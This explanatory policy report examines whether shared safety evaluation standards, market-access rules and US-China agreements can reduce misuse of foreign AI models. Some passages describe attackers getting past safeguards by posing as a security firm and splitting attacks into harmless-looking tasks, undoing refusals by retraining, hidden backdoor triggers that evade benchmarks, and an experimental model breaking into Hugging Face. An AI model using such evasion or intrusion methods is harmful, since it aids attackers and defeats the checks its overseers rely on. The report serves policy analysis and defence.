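# Whether shared safety evaluation standards can reduce misuse of foreign AI models

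## What a shared safety test is, and how it could prevent misuse

Developers and government bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each tester has tended to use its own questions, conditions and thresholds. Shared safety evaluation standards are attempts to get several developers or governments to accept the same tests, reporting methods or minimum protections. They are appealing partly because, although a government can regulate the companies on its own soil, its residents and people who wish them harm can use models built by companies elsewhere.

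The problem has grown as more people use such models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla count for August 2026, which found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built models that anyone could download. Some proposals would make a common test a condition of entering a market. Others would have governments agree on the tests with the countries that build the models. Critics doubt that tests deserve so much of the effort.

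Two government bodies supply much of the public evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates advanced models for national security risks and, by its own count, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), but its reports on Chinese models use the older abbreviation. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. The Associated Press and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimate its budget at six to eight times CAISI's. OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI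 found in their recent models.

### Foreign, closed and open-weight models

A foreign model is one whose developer is outside the jurisdiction of the government or user concerned. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is therefore foreign in the United States but not in China, and American models are foreign in most countries.

American models are themselves foreign models to users abroad, a point that American debate tends to neglect. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The operators told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked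 harmless individually. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the first intrusions, but the company could see the activity, close the accounts and warn the targets. This account is Anthropic's own, and outside security researchers complained that it gave them few technical details to check.

Anthropic could step in because Claude is a closed model, which users can reach only through a service that the developer or a licensed host controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code, and because the weights are what a person needs to repurpose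 the model. A developer can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but it has little means of enforcing the licence and cannot recall copies people already have.

Users often get a model through a host, a cloud provider or platform that runs or distributes a model someone else made. Hugging Face, the central repository for open models, is a host that distributes them. An American cloud company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines and sells access to it is also a host, and it has far more control than Hugging Face over what users do.

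These arrangements determine which protections a model can have. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights through training. For instance, the developer may train the model to decline questions about bioweapons, or remove detailed protocols for engineering pathogens from the training data. System-level safeguards are filters, monitors or access rules that the operator adds around the model, such as a second model that screens each question and answer, or a check on the user's identity. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones.

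### What evaluators measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when its refusals are reduced as far as possible. Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weakened safeguards or none for this purpose. A safeguard evaluation tests how reliably a model or service withholds harmful help. Evaluators often use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Either result can mislead on its own. A model that answers every question about pathogens but knows little biology has poor safeguards and poses little danger. A very capable model behind excellent filters may be safe as a service but hazardous as a download, because users can run it without the filters.

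For biology the quantity of interest is biological uplift: how much a model improves a person's ability to do hazardous biological work, compared with other available tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for harmful uplift of any kind:

U = HAI / H

Here H is how well people perform a task with ordinary tools such as web search, and HAI is how well they perform it with the model's help. If 10 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using web search, and 30 of another 100 complete it with the model, then U = 3. If nobody succeeds without the model but somebody succeeds with it, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues flag that outcome for the highest level of scrutiny.

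A rise from 1 novice to 3 also gives U = 3, so a reader needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the model with open documents, search engines and common software. If evaluators instead let the comparison group use a capable model that is already free to download, a new model may show no uplift. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they inform different decisions, because the first shows how much danger such models bring as a class and the second shows what withholding this particular model would achieve.

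Factuality, meaning whether a model's statements are true, is separate from safety. A model that declines to discuss a massacre has said nothing false about it, unlike one that repeats a government's denial. Benchmarks therefore tend to score truthfulness separately from refusal. Safety and factuality can also conflict. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental safeguard that trains a model on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, so that a would-be attacker fails. This might make the model safer on biology, but it would also make it less factual.

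### Four things that people call standards

Standards bodies define "standard" narrowly. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, uses their definition of a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. People debating AI safety use the word for at least four different things, and much of what they call a standard would not meet that definition.

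One kind of shared safety test is a common benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which anyone can score a model. The chipmaker NVIDIA built a suite of such tests, Model Risk Bench, with Microsoft and other partners and released it in December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the suite's underlying list of risks is also used in a public leaderboard that compares open-weight and closed models. The leaderboard includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which makes it harder for a model to do well by refusing everything. Because a ranking only compares models, someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

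A shared reporting standard lets testers choose their own test but sets how they run and describe it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance of this kind in January 2026, with voluntary practices for selecting benchmarks, running them and analysing the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November with a separate draft on uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February. Such guidance addresses the difficulty of comparing companies' results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track whether their models give dangerous assistance, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies vary their tasks, criteria and reporting so much that nobody can properly compare the findings.

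A pass mark is a set point on a test's scale. In company safety policies, it is usually a capability threshold. When tests suggest that a model could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection, the policy calls for safeguards. Crossing the threshold creates duties for the developer but does not necessarily keep the model off the market. On a safeguard evaluation, a pass mark would be a limit on how often the safeguards let harmful help through. A shared pass mark would be the same for every developer that accepted it.

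A required safeguard specifies the protection itself, such as a filter on biological requests. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open-weight and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release, but signing is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard, as of July 2025, for deciding when an advanced model's weights should become public, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

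### From a test result to a misuse that does not happen

A test can prevent misuse only if somebody acts on the result, because a score doesn't change the model's weights or the service. CAISI describes the changes made under its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. Even a government with good testers and the power to act can fail to use the test results in its decisions. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have run its own tests days before the restrictions took effect, but according to Transformer they had little influence on the decision.

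For a shared test to reduce the misuse of a foreign model, five conditions have to hold:

1. The test tracks the danger, so that a worrying score means real help to an attacker and a reassuring score means little.
2. Someone with power over the developer or host adopts the test. This may be a government, a large customer or the company's own management.
3. The developer or host adds or strengthens a safeguard as a result.
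4. The safeguard lasts in the misuser's hands.
5. The misuser has no equally good alternative.

Moderate doubts about each condition compound quickly. If each of the five conditions held in four cases out of five, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold in about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, though, a condition may be only partly met, which often reduces the benefit without eliminating it. For example, a safeguard that an expert can defeat may still stop a novice, and having to use an inferior alternative may delay an attacker by weeks.

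The four-in-five figure is only an illustration, and measured figures are hard to find. Lane notes that no formal or shared method exists for measuring what the development of standards achieves. She proposes tracing a path from inputs and activities through outputs to outcomes. In that scheme, a published test is an output and a prevented attack is an outcome, so the number of published tests, or even of companies that have signed up to them, is weak evidence of how many attacks the tests prevent.

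Test results can also help prevent misuse without any action by the developer. Evidence that models give real help with dangerous biology might lead a government to tighten its controls on laboratory supplies, which the Frontier Model Forum would class as a societal safeguard. The Forum considers such measures especially important because technical safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without such safeguards.

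### One request, followed through a service and a download

Suppose a person in Britain wants help with a step in growing a dangerous virus, and a foreign developer's closed model could give that help. UK AISI tests the model with its refusals reduced and finds that novices who use it do much better at a laboratory task chosen as a stand-in for the real one. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, so the next step depends on the developer's consent or on pressure from a government that has power over the developer. If the developer agrees to install a filter for biological content, the filter screens the person's request on servers the developer controls and blocks it. If the request gets through, another filter can block the answer, and a monitor can flag the account after repeated attempts.

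The user cannot change any of these systems but can disguise the request. The Forum warns that users can sometimes get past filters by splitting a malicious prompt into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. GTG-1002 split up its tasks in much the same way. The developer can then improve the filter for everyone who uses the service.

Now suppose that the developer has published the weights, and the same person downloads them to a private machine. No filter screens the person's request, and nobody else sees it. The only obstacle inside the model is the refusal or gap in knowledge that the developer trained into it, and the person can try to undo that with further training. UK AISI's finding may be just as accurate as before, and the developer just as willing to act on it, but the finding's value now depends on when it arrives. If it arrives before release, the developer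 can filter the training data or withhold the weights, but after release the developer can use it to improve the next version while the old one stays in circulation.

Hosts can still prevent some misuse. A person who lacks the hardware to run a large model may rent access from a cloud provider, which can apply the same sort of filter as a closed service. The British government may well have authority over that provider even when it has none over the developer.

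A person blocked by one model's filter may try another model, whether the first is a service or a download. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face wanted to investigate using commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An attacker can make the same switch, so the effect of a filter on one model depends on how well the best unfiltered model does the same task.

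## The case for making safety tests a condition of market access

A government cannot order a developer in another country to add a filter to its model, but it can decide what that developer may sell to its residents and which models companies within its borders may host. Supporters of making safety tests a condition of market access would use this power to make developers and hosts lose customers if they ignored a bad test result.

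### Test, standardise, restrict

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in Just Security in August 2026, sets out a detailed American version of this plan. Daniel Remler, who wrote it, led work on AI policy at the US State Department and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A month before the article appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a cheap open-weight model that is very good at programming, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions. Remler opposes an immediate ban. He argues that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

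Remler would start by testing Chinese models and publishing the results. American developers publish extensive documentation of their own tests and Chinese developers do not, so buyers have little information about the safety of Chinese models. Remler thinks the government could close this gap quickly. He writes that while he was at the State Department, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In a longer report published in June 2026 (CNAS 2026), he asked the department to issue a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

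The government would next work with American developers of open and closed models to turn the tests into standards. Remler wants to measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. He would also test for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, and for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Any model that met the threshold for each measurement would count as safe, whatever its origin. He expects no current Chinese model to come close to meeting them.

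Restrictions would come last and would fall mainly on companies between the developer and the user, such as cloud providers, coding platforms and sellers of business software. Remler notes that few of these companies claim to have tested the Chinese models they offer.

Hosts are a sensible target because the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights alone would take up about 1.4 terabytes and need eighteen 80-gigabyte AI chips to hold them. Few would-be attackers own that much hardware, so most would have to go through a host. This argument is weaker for small models that run on one good computer, and for users willing to rent from a host abroad.

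However, Remler's list of tests is poorly suited to misuse. Prompt injection, backdoors and propaganda mostly endanger the person or company using the model. Only jailbreak resistance bears directly on whether a user can get help to harm somebody else, and the list has no test of biological uplift. *Regulate, Don't Ban* addresses misuse better. It proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, before and after release, and suggests that market access could depend on the results.

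### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST can write testing guidelines but cannot make anyone follow them. Remler argues that other institutions can make the guidelines binding, as they did with NIST's Special Publication 800-171. That publication tells companies how to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not secret.

NIST published SP 800-171, on how contractors should protect sensitive but unclassified government information, as guidance in June 2015. That August the Department of Defense wrote it into a standard contract clause, and it later gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. From then on, a contractor that ignored the guidance was in breach of contract. The clause also required contractors to pass the same duty to subcontractors who handled the information, so the guidance bound firms that had never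 dealt with the Pentagon directly.

Checking compliance took much longer. Contractors at first vouched for themselves, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not consistently meeting the requirements. In 2020 the department began requiring them to score their own compliance, starting from 110 points and subtracting points for each unmet requirement. It did not start phasing in a certification scheme that sends outside assessors to some contractors until November 2025, ten years after the guidance appeared.

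Remler expects standards for AI models to spread in a slightly different order, starting with private buyers. A bank whose auditors have started asking about NIST's tests might ask its cloud provider whether a model has passed them. After enough such requests, the provider would find it cheaper to test every model once than to answer each customer separately. Federal agencies could then require the tests in their contracts at little cost, since the main suppliers would already be running them.

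This is plausible, but SP 800-171 is weak evidence for it. The government's demand came within months of the guidance, so the case mainly shows that a very large customer can bind its suppliers. The Pentagon was also asking contractors to fix their own networks, whereas a host that offers Kimi K3 did not train the model and may be unable to repair it, though it can put filters around it or stop offering it. A pass mark for jailbreaks would also need more frequent revision than a requirement to control who can log in to a network, because a model that resists this year's attacks may fail against next year's.

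According to Remler, CAISI lacks a clear instruction from the secretary of commerce and enough money for regular testing. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

The administration has so far kept testing voluntary. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order whose main element, according to Cybersecurity Dive, is a framework for requesting early government access to advanced models to test them for security risks. A developer can decline the request and still sell its model. The order also does little about foreign open-weight models. Moonshot has no particular reason to show an American agency its next model early, and once it publishes the weights, CAISI can download them like anyone else.

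### The legal powers behind a restriction

The federal government's simplest power is to choose what it buys, and it can change its purchasing terms quickly. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued AI contract terms in October 2026 that officials could use immediately, before formal rulemaking. Such terms apply only to government suppliers.

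Remler would use the Commerce Department's authority over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) to reach private buyers and hosts. This authority dates from a May 2019 executive order and lets the department prohibit transactions in technology from countries it treats as foreign adversaries. Commerce could use it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to services in China. Remler points to two precedents.

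In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling that software in the United States or updating copies already in use. The department reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to the machines it protects. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. A similar ban on Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, would depend on the company's ties to the Chinese state, regardless of how its models scored on safety tests.

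The January 2025 rule on connected vehicles covers a whole category of products. It prohibits certain software and hardware that link a car to outside networks or let it drive itself, if the supplier is subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the ban on most hardware with model year 2030, which gives manufacturers time to find other suppliers. Remler prefers this approach for AI because test results could determine which models and uses a rule covers.

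Neither precedent made access depend on passing a test, but both show that the department can restrict foreign technology because of who controls the supplier. Remler hopes test results would make such a restriction more precise and easier to defend in court. The vehicle rule is also an awkward precedent for restricting open-weight models because it exempts most open-source software. Publishing weights without the training code would probably not meet the rule's definition of open source, but the exemption suggests that officials saw less danger in software that anyone can inspect.

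A ban on the weights themselves could run into another legal problem. The 2019 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president regulate the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A host could argue that freely published weights are information too. The government would have an easier case against a paid hosting service than against downloads of the weights.

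### The exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian agencies

The US government has already used its purchasing power against one Chinese developer. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and published a notice of it in the Federal Register on October 20. The law grew out of a 2017 directive against Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

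The order rests on data and supply-chain grounds. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes passages of the notice in which DHS objects that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the state wide access to company systems, and that officials or contractors could send sensitive data there in their prompts. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and that researchers found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The notice's footnotes cite sources such as DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional committee's report and a security firm's analysis of the app. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is the closest it came to a safety ground. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA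 Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons.

The order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek's technology. An American company can run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers without sending anything to China, so concerns about data do not explain the order's full scope. The case against a product run this way has to depend on flaws in the model itself, and DHS says only that such flaws are possible. Published tests for those flaws would have strengthened this part of the order. This supports Remler's view that testing should come before restriction.

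Like the Pentagon's clause, the order extends to subcontractors. The law firm Wiley explains in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that many contractors must now find out whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work, and report any such use within three business days of discovering it.

*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that private use remains legal, and the order names no other Chinese developer. The month DHS made the order public, Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper citing Zhipu. The order also gives DeepSeek little reason to improve its safeguards, because better refusals would not move its servers or change Chinese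 law. If the aim is to reduce misuse, a developer needs a way to regain access by making its model safer.

### What the European Union requires of foreign providers

The European Union already has binding rules of this kind. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks) on the EU market, even if the provider is based in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market.

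The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of these duties, including the technical documentation and the representative, unless they pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale.

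The Act presumes systemic risk when the computation used in training exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Many large open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so a model can be very large and still fall below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

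A provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply equally to open-weight and closed models, and they do not include a common pass mark for the tests.

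The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This grace period covers DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, but not Kimi K3.

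These powers work best against a company that has something to lose in Europe. A developer without European customers, staff or assets could ignore a fine. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly address developers that try to stay outside the rules. If a developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market counts as the model's provider, so the duty falls on a company that the Commission can reach. A person who downloads the model for private use remains outside the rules.

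### Whether a large market's rules follow a free download

Supporters of European regulation hope that it will change models everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt a large market's strict rules worldwide because they don't want to lose the market or make a separate product for it. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she gives five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce rules and willing to set strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical to follow a different standard elsewhere.

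The European Union has a large market and strict rules, although the Commission has yet to show how well it can evaluate advanced models. The last two conditions are harder to meet. Even the developer of a closed service can switch on an extra filter only for European accounts, so a rule about system-level safeguards may change nothing elsewhere. Training a separate model for Europe costs much more, so model-level safeguards are more likely to spread to other markets.

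Safety requirements in one market may also make open-weight models safer elsewhere. A developer usually publishes one set of weights for the whole world, so if it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests to satisfy EU regulators, users in Brazil would download a model with the same training. Those users could try to remove the refusals, but the developer would have no reason to make a version without them.

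However, a developer can easily exclude Europe through a licence clause, without changing the model's weights. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has published several of its Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply in the European Union, and the American company Meta has withheld licence rights to some of its Llama models from people and companies there. A European who ignores the clause can still download the file, so the model remains available to anyone already willing to break the law.

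A developer that gives its model away also loses less if it is shut out of the European market. Many such developers would still lose revenue, because they sell access to their own hosted services or charge large users. Remler notes that Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Developers that earn money this way have a reason to satisfy European customers, but those that publish weights mainly to build their reputation can do without them. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for commercial developers and for the safeguards they build into the weights.

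European rules could also spread if other governments copied them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China could require its developers to test for dangerous capabilities, much as the European Union, California and New York do. Chinese regulators already enforce far more demanding rules on content, so they have the authority and the staff. Chinese developers would then be subject to testing rules at home, and could not avoid them by excluding Europe from their licences.

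### The charge of protectionism

Foreign developers and their governments can object that a safety test is a disguised trade barrier. After the DeepSeek order, China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the order's privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

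The best way to make a safety test fair is to hold every model to the same one, as *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes, and to publish the method. Similarly, World Trade Organization rules on technical regulations let a country restrict products for reasons such as national security or human safety, but it must treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones and restrict trade no more than its purpose requires. It is unclear how far these rules cover a model that is free to download, but they still give a reasonable idea of what a fair test would look like.

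Remler's plan meets this standard only in part. He would apply the same thresholds to American and foreign models, and he wants allied governments to join in the testing. But American developers would help write the standards, and one criterion, alignment with a foreign adversary, is almost a test of where a model comes from. He also complains that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers, and he wants Washington to weaken China's AI industry through export controls. A Chinese developer reading his article could reasonably doubt that better safeguards would gain it market access, and would then have no commercial reason to add them.

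Supporters of restrictions by country can reasonably answer that safety tests miss some threats. War on the Rocks warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks, because a backdoor may stay hidden until a very specific input activates it. A government that distrusts the developer therefore has grounds to keep its models off sensitive networks whatever they score. This reasoning, which was behind the Kaspersky ban, makes sense for military systems or power grids. It applies much less to someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen, since that danger depends on what the model can do and what it refuses, wherever the developer is.

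A foreign government could exclude American models for much the same reason Washington gave for excluding Kaspersky, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. A test aimed at misuse and applied to everyone would be easier to defend abroad. It would also require the United States to bind its own developers, which the order of June 2 does not do.

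## The case for agreeing tests with the countries that build the models

Market restrictions usually take effect after a model's release and do little to constrain developers that give their models away. The developer's own government can act earlier. The Chinese government, for example, can press a laboratory in Hangzhou to test or delay a model before anyone abroad has a copy. Supporters of cooperation therefore want governments to agree on tests with the countries that build the models, and each country to apply them to its own developers.

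### What outsiders can check in a published model

Rivals are more likely to keep an agreement on safety tests if they can catch each other breaking it. In June 2026 The Wire China published an essay on this problem by Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards. They argue that open-weight models are a good place for the United States and China to start, because researchers anywhere can download them and check whether they meet a standard. To check a closed model, a foreign government would have to trust the developer or negotiate special access.

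Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan backs open models as a source of innovation, and Beijing treats them as part of its industrial strategy. A disaster involving an open model would probably turn the public against such models in both countries. Loke and Casper would begin with a technical working group that meets regularly. If the meetings went well, the group could move on to shared standards for high-risk open models.

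A simple calculation shows how much an outsider can check. Suppose the standard says that a model may give harmful help on at most 1 percent of a certain kind of request. If the true rate is p, the chance that a tester sends n independent requests and sees no harmful answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of requests, a tester who sends 300 requests has about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A tester who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Testers in Beijing and Washington who use the same weights, requests and settings should get nearly the same result, so neither has to rely on the other's report. Having the weights also lets them run tests that a hosted service would not allow, such as training away the model's refusals to see what it can do without them.

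But the calculation covers only requests like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for unusual wording that works. It helps even less with finding a backdoor. If the trigger is a particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible triggers, and random testing has almost no chance of finding the right one. The weights also don't show what data the developer used, what its own tests found, or which filters it runs on its hosted service. And if evaluators fail to draw out a dangerous ability, somebody with better prompts or more training data may still succeed later.

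A bigger problem is that outsiders can test the weights only after release. A failed test at that point can show that the developer or its government broke a promise, which gives both a reason to keep the next one. Before release, only the developer, its home government or a tester they both accept can test the model.

An agreement limited to open-weight models would also expose Chinese developers to much more outside scrutiny than American ones, because the strongest American models are closed, while many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It would cover American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but these are not their developers' most capable models. Loke and Casper hope that early cooperation could lead to limits on dangerous capabilities in closed models as well, but Beijing would have good reason to ask for those limits from the start.

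### How testers agree on methods without a treaty

Government testers have already developed common methods, though mostly without China. In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network cannot bind anyone, but its members compare methods, publish the practices they agree on and run tests together.

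Singapore's institute led one of these joint tests in early 2025. Teams from eight countries and the EU examined two open-weight models in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.

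The models' safeguards varied with language and type of harm, and tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. The teams concluded that future tests need translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and closer checks on automated grading.

Given these findings, a model could pass a shared test in English and fail it in Telugu, so governments would have to agree on the languages as well as the pass mark. They would also need fluent speakers to write the prompts and check the grading, which is a practical reason to include more countries. But the exercise did not measure biological uplift, so it provides little evidence about whether the same institutes could agree on a test for it. A further exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on fraud, leaks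 of sensitive information and hacking. The organisers cared more about working out how to run such tests than about how the models scored.

Shared software helps methods spread too. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free program for running AI evaluations. A test written for Inspect contains the tasks, a procedure for how the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the results. Another institute can run the same code on the same weights and use the logs to investigate why the results differ. A Chinese laboratory can download Inspect without any agreement between governments. However, users still have to choose the tasks and decide what score is good enough.

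International summits have produced broader promises, some of which include China. In November 2023 China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which listed cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds for severe risk, to explain publicly how they would stay below them, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not. The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was among the first signatories, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

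DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 they and fifteen other Chinese companies signed a separate pledge, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, that includes promises to test their models for safety and to be more open about them. The pledge does not commit them to setting thresholds beyond which they would stop.

Zhipu's record shows how slowly such promises can work. The signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline. More than a year later, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin reported in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that Zhipu was preparing a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. The framework would treat green-tier models as safe to publish in full. The developer would release yellow-tier models in stages and give vetted researchers controlled access,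 and it would hold back red-tier models until a review was complete. If Zhipu follows this framework, it will decide how much access to allow before it releases a model.

### OpenAI's proposal for international standards

On September 21, 2026, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council, OpenAI published a plan for standards that would apply across borders. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that under the plan, AI safety institutes around the world would help set standards through CAISI. The institutes would agree on how to classify incidents and how to track and report cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

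OpenAI argues that countries cannot easily compare risks while each has its own tests and definition of an incident. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, shared standards could cover how testers measure capabilities, how people supervise automated research and when a company has to report an incident. They would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants the standards to cover both open and closed models.

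The plan focuses mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Much of the plan therefore addresses loss of human control. It would help reduce misuse mainly by giving governments a common way to measure capabilities.

It is also unclear what part China would play. NDTV Profit names institutes in countries such as India, Japan, Britain and Germany as possible partners, and China does not belong to the International Network. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* has a section headed "The United States should lead", and its *Keeping America out in front on AI* refers to sharing evaluations among "democracies and like-minded nations". A standard from such a group might still influence Chinese developers who want foreign customers, but they would have had no say in it.

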